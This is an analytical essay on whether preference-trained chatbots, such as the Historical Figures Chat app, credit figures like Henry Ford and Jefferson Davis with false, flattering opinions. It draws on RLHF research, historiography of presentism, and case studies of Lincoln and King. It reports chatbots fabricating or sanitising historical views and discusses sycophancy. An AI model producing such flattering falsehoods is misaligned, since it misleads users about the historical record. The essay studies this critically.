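# Do preference-trained language models attribute false, morally flattering opinions to historical figures?

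## The claim and the training it blames

When asked what dead people believed, chatbots sometimes make them seem kinder or more modern than the historical record supports. One explanation is preference training, in which developers tune a language model towards the answers people like best. The most notorious examples come from Historical Figures Chat, an iPhone app launched in January 2023 by Sidhant Chadda, a software engineer. The app used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to imitate more than 20,000 people, and Chadda hoped it would become a tool for teaching history.

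Testers soon questioned the app's versions of notorious figures. Zane Cooper, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, asked the simulated Henry Ford about his antisemitism. The real Ford had published numerous anti-Jewish articles. According to The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis*, the simulated Ford replied that he did not hate Jewish people and that the articles "were wrong and offensive, and I deeply regret them". The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History* quoted the same persona as saying that Ford's "reputation as an antisemite is based on a few isolated incidents". Andrew Jackson held almost a hundred people in slavery and signed the Indian Removal Act. Futurism reported that the simulated Jackson, asked whether he was a racist, answered "I treated everyone fairly, regardless of their race" and claimed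 that his policies helped Native Americans assimilate "while still preserving their autonomy". The simulated Jefferson Davis, president of the Confederacy, denied supporting slavery and said, "I believe that all individuals should be free."

The Nazi personas were less consistent. In one reply, the persona of Heinrich Himmler, who directed the Holocaust, regretted that his actions "went much further than I intended". In other tests, which The Jerusalem Post summarised, it denied any involvement. When NBC News tested the Hitler persona, the app called the killing of the Jews "a terrible mistake" and also "necessary", because they "posed a threat to Germany and Europe in general". The regret is invented and flatters Hitler, but the rest of the reply does not.

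On 15 February 2023 Maxwell, a technology entrepreneur who writes about antisemitism, ran a longer test on a competing app, Hello History, which also used GPT-3. She first asked Napoleon and Einstein questions she knew the answers to, and their replies were generally correct. Then she put four questions to Henry Ford about *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, the forged plan for Jewish world domination that Ford had circulated in America. The persona said he had seen the book as "a cautionary tale" about groups in power and had wanted a society of equality and fairness. When she told him he was surely an antisemite, he answered "Absolutely not." Asked for sources, he gave none and mentioned the many Jewish people he had worked with. Asked how he could then publish such a book, he replied that he did not support its contents and had published it because he believed in free speech. Within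 four questions the persona had both endorsed the book's message and disowned it, while consistently claiming good intentions.

Cooper told The Washington Post it was as if all these ghosts had "hired the same PR consultants". The remark describes the complaint well, but it is vaguer than it sounds.

### Three claims in one

The complaint bundles together three claims:

1. The attributions are false. (An attribution is a statement that a particular person held an opinion or said certain words.)
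2. The errors lean towards the morally flattering side, so that they make people look better by present-day standards more often than they make them look worse.
3. Preference training causes the lean.

Someone could accept the first and reject the other two, or accept the first two and think the cause lies elsewhere.

The opinion attributed to Jefferson Davis is easy to show false, because Davis defended slavery in public for years. Ford's case is less clear. In 1927, while facing a libel suit, he signed a public apology for the articles. He may not have meant it, but the record gives some support to a simulated Ford who regrets the articles, and none to one who was never an antisemite. Chadda's defence, at least of Himmler's denials, was that real people are not always honest and that a politician will give a political answer, as he told NBC. That is a fair point about role-play, since faithfully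 imitating a guilty man's lie is not an error about what he would have said. But it doesn't apply to Davis, who had no wish to hide his opinion. Some questions also have no answer for the app to get wrong, because the person left no record or died before the issue arose, as David Ben-Gurion had when an Israeli news site asked the app for his view of the country's 2023 judicial reform.

Some of the worst answers contain no false statements. In January 2025 the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tried an Anne Frank chatbot from the company SchoolAI and found that it avoided blaming the Nazis for her death. Wilkins, in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank*, quoted its reply, "Instead of focusing on blame, let's remember the importance of learning from the past." This is sanitization, which means leaving out or softening damaging facts without stating an outright falsehood. *Do LLMs Rewrite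 History?* (2026) found it far more common than fabrication in tests of how models describe historical events. Sanitization is related to the Ford replies, but a study that counts only false attributions would miss it.

It is harder to show that the errors tend to flatter than to show that they are false, because the examples come from a badly skewed sample. Cooper chose antisemitism because he expected it to be the app's weak point, and users shared the replies that shocked them. With someone like Himmler, almost any false opinion a chatbot attributes to him will make him look better. A fair test would need historical figures whom errors could make look either better or worse, and a count of both kinds of error, which nobody who posted screenshots in January 2023 was keeping.

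As for the cause, it helps to know what preference training is.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous quantity of writing. At this stage it is called a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of how one responds. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 supplied George W. Bush, then continued with fragments about John McCain, an executive order on faith-based organisations and the governor of Florida. Tülu 3, a model with the full course of assistant training, answered in two sentences that included Bush's dates in office. A base model asked about Ford and the Jews will continue the text as such texts tend to continue, which could produce a biography, an apologia or a rant.

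The standard method for getting from one to the other dates from 2022, when OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts. OpenAI then trained the model to predict those answers, using about 13,000 prompts in all. This step teaches the model to answer a question rather than continue the text.

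For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine model-generated answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to fit a reward model, a second language model altered to take in a prompt and an answer and output a single score. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two answers' scores matches the odds that a contractor would prefer one to the other. If the scores are equal, each answer should be preferred half the time, and if they differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer should be preferred about 73% of the time. The reward model is never given the reasons for the contractors' choices, so it learns to score answers by whatever features tend to go with being preferred. If contractors liked a contrite Ford better than a hateful one, contrition would raise an answer's score whether or not it was accurate.

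In the last step, the assistant answers new prompts and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Some developers replace the human judges, who are slow and expensive, with a language model that picks the better answer. These methods all count as preference training because they rely on judgments that one answer is better than another. A newer stage, which Lambert treats separately, rewards answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to mathematics problems.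 This seems unlikely to help with Ford's private convictions, which no program can check.

When contractors compared answers for training InstructGPT, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user first. It asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only for the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned from judgments in which truth was not the top priority. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. These conditions could allow a bias of the kind the claim describes.

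Yet InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, which had no preference training. On tasks where the answer should use only information from a text the user supplied, such as summaries, InstructGPT added invented material 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. These results are evidence against the view that preference training simply makes models less truthful.

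They do not refute the claim, though. Someone chatting with a simulated Ford supplies no source text for the model to follow, so the summary result may not apply. More importantly, an error rate doesn't show whether the errors are too kind or too harsh. Suppose a base model gets 40 out of 100 answers about Ford wrong, half of them too kind and half too harsh. Preference training then cuts the errors to 20, of which 18 are too kind. The training has halved the mistakes but introduced a bias in Ford's favor, and a study that reports only accuracy would show only the improvement.

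### Making things up and pleasing people

Two words come up constantly in this debate, and people often use them as if they covered the Ford case between them.

Hallucination is a confident statement by a model that its sources or the facts do not support. Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, summarise an OpenAI paper that traces much of it to scoring. In training, "I don't know" earns a model no more credit than a wrong answer, so it loses nothing by guessing. This explanation gives no reason to expect the guesses to be morally flattering, and many are not. For example, ChatGPT made an error that did not flatter Julius Streicher when the historian Lorna Waddington asked it about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938. It named Streicher as the author, but Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*, points out that he published the book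 and Ernst Hiemer wrote it.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give users the answers they want to hear, even when those answers are untrue. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) proposes the word "complacent" instead, arguing that a sycophant has motives and a social position to protect, while a language model has neither. The objection is reasonable, but "sycophancy" is the established term, and it isn't misleading as long as it refers to a pattern in the output.

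Sycophancy concerns the user, whereas the Ford replies flatter Ford. A false claim that Ford treated everyone with respect would please a user who admires him, but not a hostile one. Maxwell told the Ford persona that he was "an antisemite for sure", and the model wrongly denied it, although a model that simply agreed with its user would have admitted it. Evidence that preference training makes models agree with users, however strong, would therefore not by itself explain why they defend historical figures. The explanation needs a further step, perhaps that raters liked polite and inoffensive speech whoever the supposed speaker was.

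### What else could have done it

Preference training has at least four rivals:

- The training text may already contain the flattering version, in company histories and admiring biographies, and a base model would then repeat it without any help from raters.
- The model may be guessing, filling gaps in what it has learned about a person with the sort of thing public figures usually say.
- Safety training, which teaches models to avoid hateful content, may stop a model from voicing a bigot's real opinions even for a history lesson.
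- Role-play prompts may be at fault, since they demand a fluent performance in the first person, and *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that simply telling current models to write as people from the past gives convincing results.

Safety training and preference training overlap because developers often use preference comparisons for safety training. When they do, the dispute is about which preferences caused the false attributions.

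In *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025), SchoolAI blamed its Anne Frank bot's answers on its own role-play instructions, which told the bot to keep replies short and stay "in character". Before the fix, when asked "Who killed you?", the bot answered that she had died of illness in a concentration camp, then changed the subject. Afterwards it named Bergen-Belsen and added a note that the Nazi regime had orchestrated the Holocaust. The company described new prompts and safeguards, but no new training of the model. This is decent evidence that a prompt can repair such an answer, but weaker evidence that the original prompt caused it, because a firm instruction can also override a habit that a model acquired in training. The question still matters in practice because Humy.ai offers schools more than 1,200 simulated figures, and now promises on its home page, *Social Studies AI Platform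 for K-12 Teachers*, that they quote real sources.

The evidence from Historical Figures Chat doesn't distinguish between these causes. It is an anecdote about an early model, and the app's output may also have been filtered. Chadda told NBC that when he detected racist, sexist or hateful output he deleted it completely, and NBC got an error message when it asked Hitler and other Nazis for their general views on Jews. A filter like that could produce the whole pattern by itself. If the model had Ford state his real views half the time and repent the other half, users would see mainly the repentant answers.

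It is unclear whether the app's model had gone through RLHF. In *Historical Figures*, the app's launch page on Product Hunt, Chadda wrote only that it was "built off of GPT-3", and OpenAI sold several models under that name. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains the difference between two of them. OpenAI trained davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, using RLHF with a reward model. It trained the predecessor, davinci-002, to imitate human demonstrations and model answers that, according to a description relayed in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, human raters had given 7 out of 7. Human judgments shaped both models, but only davinci-003 had the training that the claim blames. Chadda launched his app about five weeks after davinci-003 came out and could have used either.

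## When attributing an opinion to a dead person is a mistake

The app was plainly wrong to attribute to Jefferson Davis the view that all individuals should be free, whichever model it used. Most questions about a historical figure's opinions are harder to answer, because the figure may have said one thing to a crowd and another to a friend, or may never have mentioned the subject. Anyone counting a chatbot's false attributions therefore needs a rule for what makes an attribution false, and historians have argued over such rules for about a century.

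### Modern motives for old deeds

In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield attacked a habit of British historians who sympathised with Protestants and with the Whigs, the party that had championed Parliament against the Crown. These historians started with something they valued in their own day, such as religious liberty, and looked back for the people who had helped it along. They made those people heroes and portrayed them as rather like themselves. One favourite was Martin Luther, who seemed to have been fighting for freedom of conscience because he had defied the pope and that freedom came later. Butterfield argued that Luther wanted no such thing, and that toleration grew out of a long struggle between Protestants and Catholics which neither side had meant to end that way.

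Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on King John in 1215, had a similar reputation as a founding document of modern liberty. Specialists then showed that it had different implications in its feudal setting. Butterfield thought the historian's job was to destroy false analogies between one age and another in this way, not to "hunt for the present in the past".

The Whig historian's mistake is to assume that someone who did something we admire had the motive we would have had. Luther really did defy the pope, but we can't infer from this that he did it for our reasons. A historian or a chatbot can make this mistake even when every event and date is correct.

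Historians now call this presentism, which means reading present-day ideas or values into the past, or judging the past by them. David Hackett Fischer included it in *Historians' Fallacies* (1970) and described it as interpreting an earlier event in terms of what came after. He listed separately what he called the historian's fallacy, the assumption that people understood their own situation as well as a later historian does. A historian would commit this fallacy by assuming that people who took up arms in 1618 knew the war would last thirty years.

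Quentin Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, criticized scholars who read the great works of philosophy and politics as answers to timeless questions. He called their typical errors mythologies. In the mythology of doctrines, a scholar expects each classic writer to have had a view on every topic the scholar thinks important, and builds one out of stray remarks. For example, Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century Italian, commented on rulers carrying out laws that the people make. Later readers credited him with the doctrine of the separation of powers, which nobody formulated until long after his death. Apps that imitate the dead repeat this mistake by supplying a view on any topic a user types in.

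The mythology of prolepsis is the mistake of confusing what an action later led to with what the person was trying to do. John Locke's theory of knowledge helped prepare the way for George Berkeley, who denied that matter exists. But as Skinner points out, Locke could hardly have intended to anticipate Berkeley, who was a small child when Locke's *Essay* came out.

Skinner accepted a description of what someone meant or did only if that person could have been brought to accept it. The description may use words the person did not use. A historian could explain to Locke what "empiricist" means, and Locke might well agree that he was one. Skinner also conceded that an observer can sometimes explain a person's behaviour better than the person could, as psychoanalysts hope to do, but he ruled out any account that depends on categories the person did not have.

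Skinner's test is good at catching anachronism but poor at catching flattery. Henry Ford would have understood, and gladly accepted, a description of himself as a fair-minded man who published the *Protocols* out of respect for free speech. Passing the test shows only that an attribution is possible, so one still needs evidence that it is true.

Skinner also drew a much stronger conclusion, that there are no perennial problems in philosophy, because writers in different periods are not asking the same thing. If he were right, almost every question a modern user puts to a dead person would be confused. *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, a critique of his later work, criticizes this part of the theory, and the conclusion does look too strong. Davis and the abolitionists argued for years about whether one person may own another, and a modern reader can follow the argument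 without help. One can use the test without accepting that there are no perennial problems.

### Belief and blame

Presentism can affect either statements about what a person thought ("Davis defended slavery") or judgments of him ("Davis deserves contempt"), and people who complain about it often don't say which they mean. Hellerma (2025), in a survey of the debate, lists anachronism, teleology and moralism among the distortions that presentism produces. Anachronism and teleology (telling history as if it had always been heading for the present) lead to false statements about what people thought. Moralism need not, because someone can condemn Davis by the standards of the present while describing his opinions accurately.

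The difference matters here because the two sorts of presentism can have opposite effects. Lynn Hunt complained in *Against Presentism* (2002) that modernity had become the standard by which most of the past falls short. A reader who applies that standard will tend to think badly of dead people. The app instead gave the simulated Ford and Davis opinions that a modern audience would approve of, which left the audience with little to condemn.

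If a chatbot accurately reports Abraham Lincoln's words about race and adds that they were racist by present-day standards, a historian may find the addition unhelpful, but it attributes nothing false to Lincoln. Leaving the words out to protect his reputation is sanitization. Telling the user that Lincoln wanted full social equality between the races is false attribution. Verdicts like "ahead of his time" are partly factual because they compare a person with contemporaries, whose views anyone can look up.

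### The case for presentism

Hunt, writing as president of the American Historical Association, said that presentism "admits of no ready solution", since historians cannot escape their own time. She recommended a fruitful tension between present concerns and respect for the past. New concerns often reveal things that earlier historians missed.

Twenty years later another AHA president started a row on the same subject. James Sweet's *Is History History?* (2022), a column in the association's magazine, argued that too many scholars cared about the past only "through the prism of contemporary social justice issues", as quoted in History News Network's *Two Cheers for Presentism*. One of his examples was the 1619 Project, a *New York Times* series that put slavery at the centre of American history. Sweet wanted historians to interpret the past within the worlds of the people who lived in it.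 The column appeared on 17 August, and by 19 August he had added an apology, in which he took responsibility for harm to colleagues and said he had shut down a conversation he had hoped to open. The magazine then invited two critics, Malcolm Foley and Priya Satia, to respond.

Some of the replies were closer to Sweet's position than the uproar suggests. A letter that Perspectives on History printed that September called his thoughts deep, partially mistaken and risky. Its writer agreed that history should be more than ammunition for current politics, but thought that the presentist bias in recent work on race in the Middle Ages was not unwarranted. *What AHA President James Sweet Got Wrong—And Right* (2022), published by Clio and the Contemporary, argued that Sweet had misread Hunt, mistaking a description of an unavoidable paradox for a warning to keep presentism out. Historians write for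 living readers about topics those readers consider important. The article noted that a history written entirely from its subjects' point of view is a memoir.

David Armitage went further in *In Defense of Presentism* (2023). He thinks historians have become averse to moral questions and risk putting themselves out of business if they cannot explain to the public why their work matters now. In his view, the past raises ethical questions for the present, and only historians who embrace presentism will recognize them.

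The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that stepping outside the present is impossible even in principle. He used the word "horizon" for everything a person can see from where they stand, including assumptions they have never examined. Readers bring their own horizon to an old text, and without it they would have no questions to ask and no way of recognising an answer. Understanding comes when the reader's horizon fuses with the text's, and the reader's assumptions may change along the way. Gadamer also insisted that readers should bring out the tension between the text and the present instead of smoothing it over, so his view doesn't excuse giving Ford nicer opinions than he held. A simulated Ford who agrees with readers about everything can't surprise them as a real text can.

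None of these arguments supports attributing to dead people opinions they did not hold. Armitage is concerned with why anyone should study the past, and the quarrel over Sweet was largely about which subjects historians choose and for what political ends. Many historians later settled on a compromise, that present-day concerns may guide which questions they ask so long as those concerns don't distort how they use the evidence.

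That compromise is compatible with Skinner's test, as an example from the historian David Bell shows. The historian Claire Cage used the history of sexuality, a field that owes a great deal to present-day interests, to explain why so many French revolutionaries were so hostile to the Catholic Church. Cage argued that educated French people had stopped admiring celibacy during the Enlightenment and had begun to see it as an unhealthy suppression of natural impulses that left priests twisted and corrupt. This would explain why revolutionaries expected ex-priests to prove their loyalty by getting married. A revolutionary could have recognised Cage's explanation as a description of what he thought, even though the question behind it is modern.

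Statements about a dead person's later influence are also acceptable, provided nobody mistakes them for statements about intention. One can say that Locke influenced liberalism without saying that he set out to found it. Moral judgments are acceptable too, as long as the speaker presents them as their own. The mistake is to attribute a present-day opinion to a dead person.

### How readers made sense of Lincoln

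For *Reading Abraham Lincoln*, Sam Wineburg (1998) watched two historians try to avoid that error. Both were white men and full professors at leading American history departments. One had spent his career on Lincoln and the Civil War, while the other worked on American history but had not studied the period closely since graduate school. Wineburg gave them seven documents, asked what these showed about Lincoln's views on race, and recorded the historians thinking aloud as they read.

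Three of the documents in the packet were by Lincoln and spanned 21 years: a letter he wrote as a young lawyer, his reply to Stephen Douglas in their 1858 debate at Ottawa, Illinois, and an 1862 address to free Black men about founding a colony in Central America. The packet also included Douglas's opening speech from Ottawa, two defences of racial hierarchy, one by John Bell Robinson and one by John Van Evrie, and a statement by the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison.

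Douglas told the crowd at Ottawa that Lincoln believed God had made the races equal. The specialist doubted it at once, saying it didn't sound like the way Lincoln would put it. Within four minutes he had laid out the issues Lincoln's position depended on, such as the conflict between natural rights and a Constitution that permitted slavery. Douglas meant his description to damage Lincoln in 1858, but a chatbot that repeated it today would be flattering him. Whether a false attribution flatters someone depends on the audience's values, so the claim examined here has to specify present-day values.

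The other historian was soon lost and unsure what he knew about Lincoln. Wineburg counted 21 moments when he admitted ignorance or puzzlement, compared with seven for the specialist. The historian also went back to earlier documents 20 times, while the specialist did so three times. After reading Robinson's claim that God had ordained Africans to be slaves, he searched Lincoln's texts for any similar link between God and slavery. He found that Lincoln rested his case on the natural rights in the Declaration of Independence. Lincoln had mentioned God in the early letter, but only as making the worst human conditions tolerable. The historian took 43 minutes to define the central issues, but he ended roughly where the specialist had started.

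In an earlier study, Wineburg and a colleague gave the same documents to 14 college students training to be teachers. Some took Lincoln's words at face value, as if the date and the audience made no difference. More careful students saw that the words needed a context, but they supplied one from their own world of speechwriters, press conferences and spin doctors. When Lincoln seemed to contradict himself, they assumed he was telling each audience what it wanted to hear, like a modern candidate. Wineburg concluded that presentism is "our psychological condition at rest", not just a bad habit, and that people need training to resist it.

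Two historians are too few to show how often historians in general avoid presentism, and the comparison with the students draws on two separate studies. Wineburg's work is useful because it describes in detail what the non-specialist did. The non-specialist treated an apparent contradiction as a sign that he was missing something, and he looked further before interpreting it. A chatbot that produces a fluent reply in seconds doesn't show the user any such process.

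One word in the Ottawa speech shows how much such care can matter. Lincoln conceded outright that there was a physical difference between the races, but said only that there was "perhaps" a difference in moral or intellectual endowment. Modern readers usually miss the word or take it for a quibble. Wineburg, following the historian Garry Wills, explains that being agnostic on this point was the liberal position in the 1850s.

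Education Week (2012), in an article about a history curriculum that grew out of Wineburg's research, reported that in 1858 Lincoln viewed Black people as morally and intellectually inferior but believed they were entitled to equal rights under the law. This summary is too harsh about the first view, because it omits the "perhaps" with which Lincoln qualified it, and too generous about the second. Lincoln claimed for Black Americans the natural rights in the Declaration of Independence, including the right to eat the bread they earned, but in the same speech he denied any purpose of introducing "political and social equality".

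### "Everyone thought that way then"

People who have learned to distrust flattering anachronisms can make the opposite mistake of assuming that everyone in the past shared its worst opinions. In the 1862 address, Lincoln spoke of men "capable of thinking as white men". The specialist in Wineburg's study said that Lincoln was open to criticism by present-day standards for bringing colour into it, but thought he had probably meant free men, since Lincoln had never seen a white man enslaved. The properly historical method, the specialist said, would be to find out whether any abolitionists of the time put it differently. From what he recalled of recent research, many of them had thought in much the same way, which would weaken the criticism.

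The check can support or weaken the defence that Lincoln "was a man of his time". If his contemporaries did speak differently, he fell short of a standard available in his own day, and the defence is a poor one. People in every period have disagreed, and Garrison's statement was in the same packet as Robinson's. Writers who claim that "everyone in those days accepted" something usually leave out the nearly four million Americans who were living in slavery in 1860.

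This matters for fixing chatbots as well as for judging them. Suppose a developer sees a model portray Jefferson Davis as repentant, and instructs it to assume that historical figures held the typical prejudices of their period. Its answers for Davis would improve, but its answers for Garrison would get worse. The average opinion of a period is a reasonable basis for guessing the views of someone we know nothing about. It is poor evidence about a particular person who left writings, and famous people are often famous because they disagreed with most of their contemporaries.

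### Three kinds of question

The historians' arguments suggest sorting questions by what the person could have left behind:

- **Documented questions** are those on which the person left a record. An acceptable answer reports it, with its date, its audience and any qualifications such as Lincoln's "perhaps". If the person changed their mind or contradicted themselves, the answer should report that too.
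- **Silent questions** concern an issue that existed in the person's lifetime but on which they left no known record. The acceptable answer is abstention, which means saying that the record does not settle the question. It may add indirect evidence, such as what the person's close allies thought, if it labels this as inference.
- **Anachronistic questions** concern an issue that did not yet exist in that form, so the person could not have had a view. An acceptable answer explains this and doesn't give a yes or a no. It may offer the nearest documented opinion, with a warning about the gap.

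A chatbot should decline to attribute an opinion to a dead person only when the historical record doesn't show what that person thought. The evidence of Davis's view of slavery is clear, so claiming uncertainty about it is another way of protecting his reputation. Ford's record is more complicated, but it still contains evidence of his views. A good answer would describe his articles, his apology and the lawsuit that prompted it.

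When the historical record doesn't show what someone thought about a question, an invented answer counts as an error even if it happens to be true. The complaint about chatbots covers unsupported attributions as well as false ones, and users can't tell a lucky guess from a documented fact. A hedged claim such as "She would probably have supported it" still attributes an opinion, and the "probably" needs evidence just as a flat statement would. Relying on what sounds plausible for the period is also risky, because even experts find that hard to judge.

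The boundaries between these kinds of question are blurry. Calling a question silent makes a claim about everything the person wrote or said, so one letter in an archive can refute it. Small changes of wording can also move a question from one kind to another. "Did Lincoln favour political equality in 1858?" is documented, while "Would Lincoln have supported affirmative action?" is anachronistic. "Did Lincoln believe in equality?" could be either, and a good answer would start by asking which kind of equality the user meant.

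### Martin Luther King's advice column

Martin Luther King Jr. is a useful test because training gives chatbots a strong incentive to make flattering errors about him, and because his record is more varied and surprising than his reputation suggests. From September 1957 to December 1958 he wrote "Advice for Living", a monthly column in *Ebony*, the leading magazine for Black Americans. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, an editor, Lerone Bennett, sent readers' letters to King in Montgomery, and King's secretary probably typed up the replies. Readers wrote about subjects as different as atomic tests and unfaithful husbands.

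In King's advice column for January 1958, a boy wrote that he felt about boys the way he ought to feel about girls. He didn't want his parents to know, and he asked where he could go for help. Ebony's *Martin Luther King Jr.'s Advice for Living Parallels Black American Challenges* reprints the whole reply. King told him that the problem was not uncommon but needed careful attention, and that the feeling was "probably not an innate tendency" but culturally acquired. He called it a habit, said that the boy had suppressed or repressed his reasons for adopting it, and recommended a good psychiatrist to help him uncover the experiences behind it. King added that the boy was already on the right road towards a solution because he recognised the problem honestly and wanted to solve it.

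The words are very likely King's own. Stanford University's catalogue of his papers lists a four-page *Draft, Answers for Advice for Living* in his handwriting, from late October 1957, and indexes it under homosexuality. The answer to "What did King tell the boy who was attracted to boys?" is therefore documented, and a chatbot should be able to give it.

Human summaries of the reply already lean in both directions. The King Institute's *Advice for Living*, an encyclopedia entry from the Stanford centre that publishes his papers, says King reassured the boy and advised him to see a psychiatrist. Both points are fair, but the entry omits the word "habit" and the search for a cause, so a reader could easily picture something closer to modern counselling. PinkNews' *Martin Luther King Jr's advice to closeted gay teen in 1958* (2023) called the reply unusually kind for its time. The Christian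 Post filed it under the heading "King opposed homosexuality" and noted that he had called it a problem. He had, but the boy had used the word first, and King's reply never mentions sin, a striking omission for a Baptist minister. Ebony's modern commentary says that the answer "missed the mark", which judges King without changing the facts.

A chatbot would be wrong to say that King told the boy to accept himself as he was, which would flatter King, or that he condemned the boy as a sinner, which would damage King's reputation. The claim that King affirmed the boy's identity would also fail Skinner's test, because King thought the boy had acquired a habit and could not have recognised "affirming his identity" as a description of what he was doing.

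The claim that King's response was "unusually kind for its time" can be checked in the way Wineburg's specialist proposed for Lincoln. In 1958, American psychiatrists officially classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and every state treated gay sex as a crime. Sending the boy to a doctor, without threats or scripture, was gentle by those standards. But King's explanation was not the only one available, and it would be wrong to say that nobody in 1958 knew better. The Mattachine Society had been campaigning for gay men since the early 1950s, and in 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study in which expert judges could not tell gay men from straight men by their psychological test results.

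On other subjects, King was ahead of most Americans. In the column for September 1957, a woman asked whether she should marry the white man she loved, although both sets of parents objected. King replied that races do not marry, individuals do, and that there was nothing morally wrong with an interracial marriage, though the couple should understand the obstacles. A 1958 Gallup poll found that 4% of Americans approved of marriages between white and Black people, so a model that guessed King's view from the average opinion would get it badly wrong. A model that reported his view correctly would make him look good by present-day standards, so a study of flattery has to check flattering answers against the historical record before counting them as false.

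King's December 1957 reply about birth control is harder to summarise. A mother of seven in Harlem asked whether her husband was right to call it sinful. King said her husband was wrong and that women must be more than "breeding machines". In the same paragraph he wrote that a woman's primary obligation was motherhood. Quoting only the first remark would make King sound entirely modern, even though the quotation would be accurate.

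The record may be silent on whether King thought states should stop punishing gay sex. This was already an issue in his lifetime. Illinois repealed its law in the early 1960s, and PinkNews notes that no other state did so before he died. The January reply doesn't mention the law. If a search of his sermons, letters and interviews also turned up nothing, the right answer would be that he left no known opinion.

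The indirect evidence would not justify a more confident answer. Bayard Rustin, one of King's most trusted advisers, was gay, and King plainly valued him. But in 1960, when a congressman threatened to spread a false story that the two men were lovers, King let Rustin resign. Three years later Rustin organised the March on Washington. One can argue from this history that King was tolerant or that he was cautious, but neither conclusion establishes what he thought of a criminal statute.

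Users seem most likely to ask the anachronistic question of whether King would have supported the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that same-sex couples may marry anywhere in the United States. He had been dead for 47 years by then. A few activists had raised the idea of same-sex marriage while he was alive, and *ONE*, an early gay magazine, put "Homosexual Marriage?" on its cover in 1953, but the country was not yet debating the constitutional question that the court answered. A careful answer would include this context, and might then mention his commitment to equality before the law as a reason to think he would have supported the decision and the January 1958 reply as a reason to think he would not. Even people who had known him drew opposite conclusions. In 1998 his widow, Coretta Scott King, quoted his words in support of gay rights. In 2004 his daughter Bernice lit a torch at his tomb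 to open a march whose aims included a constitutional ban on same-sex marriage.

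## False attributions that exist before preference training

People were crediting Martin Luther King with views on events that followed his death well before chatbots could do so. In May 2011, after American forces killed Osama bin Laden, Jessica Dovey, an American teaching English in Japan, wrote on Facebook that she would "not rejoice in the death of one, not even an enemy". She followed this with a genuine passage from King about how returning hate for hate multiplies hate, and put quotation marks around his words only. As friends copied the post, the quotation marks disappeared, and her sentence soon circulated as King's.

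A base model, which has only learned to predict text, could attribute false, flattering opinions to historical figures because people had already done so in the text it learned from. It could also do this by guessing when its training text doesn't answer a question.

### How humane quotations reach famous names

The best-known example is the line in which Voltaire disapproves of what you say but will "defend to the death your right to say it". Evelyn Beatrice Hall, an English biographer, wrote it in 1906 to describe Voltaire's reaction when the French authorities burned a book by the philosopher Helvétius. The quotation site WIST (2016) reprints the passage, in which Voltaire exclaims "What a fuss about an omelette!" and Hall adds that the famous sentence "was his attitude now". Hall put her summary of his attitude in quotation marks, but later wrote that the words were her own and should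 not have had them. A French version, addressed to an abbé, now exists and could be mistaken for an original that Hall translated.

A contributor to Oxford University Press's blog wrote that "we have collectively decided that Voltaire should have said it". The sentence flatters him. Voltaire campaigned bravely for victims of religious persecution, but in 1764 he also published an anonymous pamphlet suggesting that the authorities in Geneva should execute Jean-Jacques Rousseau.

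Leonardo da Vinci's most quoted opinion about animals comes from Dmitry Merezhkovsky's historical novel about him, published in Russian around 1901. In the novel, a pupil writes in his diary that Leonardo predicted people would one day look on the murder of animals as they now look on the murder of men. Both the diary and the prediction are fictional, but later collections of quotations printed a version of the prediction as Leonardo's own words. Leonardo probably did avoid meat, since Andrea Corsali, a traveller of his time, compared him to people in India who ate nothing containing blood. But the record doesn't support the claim that he foresaw the modern animal rights movement.

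The wording of "Be the change you wish to see in the world", usually attributed to Gandhi, seems to come from Arleen Lorrance, a Brooklyn schoolteacher who wrote in 1974 about being "the change you want to see happen". Gandhi expressed a related idea in 1913, when he wrote that "if we could change ourselves, the tendencies in the world would also change". Few people have heard of Lorrance, so her name gives the quotation less authority than Gandhi's does.

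Nigel Rees, a British collector of quotations, uses the term "Churchillian drift" for the process in which the originator of a quotation is "elbowed to one side and replaced by someone more famous" (Forbes, 2009, excerpted in A Way with Words' *Churchillian Drift*). Richard Langworth, who has edited four books of authenticated Churchill quotations, told Smithsonian Magazine that at least 80 famous sayings credited to Churchill may not be his. The famous exchange of insults attributed to Churchill and Lady Astor probably took place between her and his friend F. E. Smith, who may have been repeating an old joke.

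As the Astor story shows, quotations drift towards famous people, who aren't necessarily virtuous. False quotations tend to exaggerate the reputation a person already has, so Churchill gets witty and defiant lines, Gandhi and King get kind ones, and notorious people get cruel ones. Marie Antoinette almost certainly never said "Let them eat cake". Rousseau told the story about an unnamed princess in his *Confessions*, in a part he wrote when Marie Antoinette was still a child in Austria. There is no good evidence that Stalin called one death a tragedy and a million deaths a statistic, and the German satirist Kurt Tucholsky published much the same joke in the 1920s.

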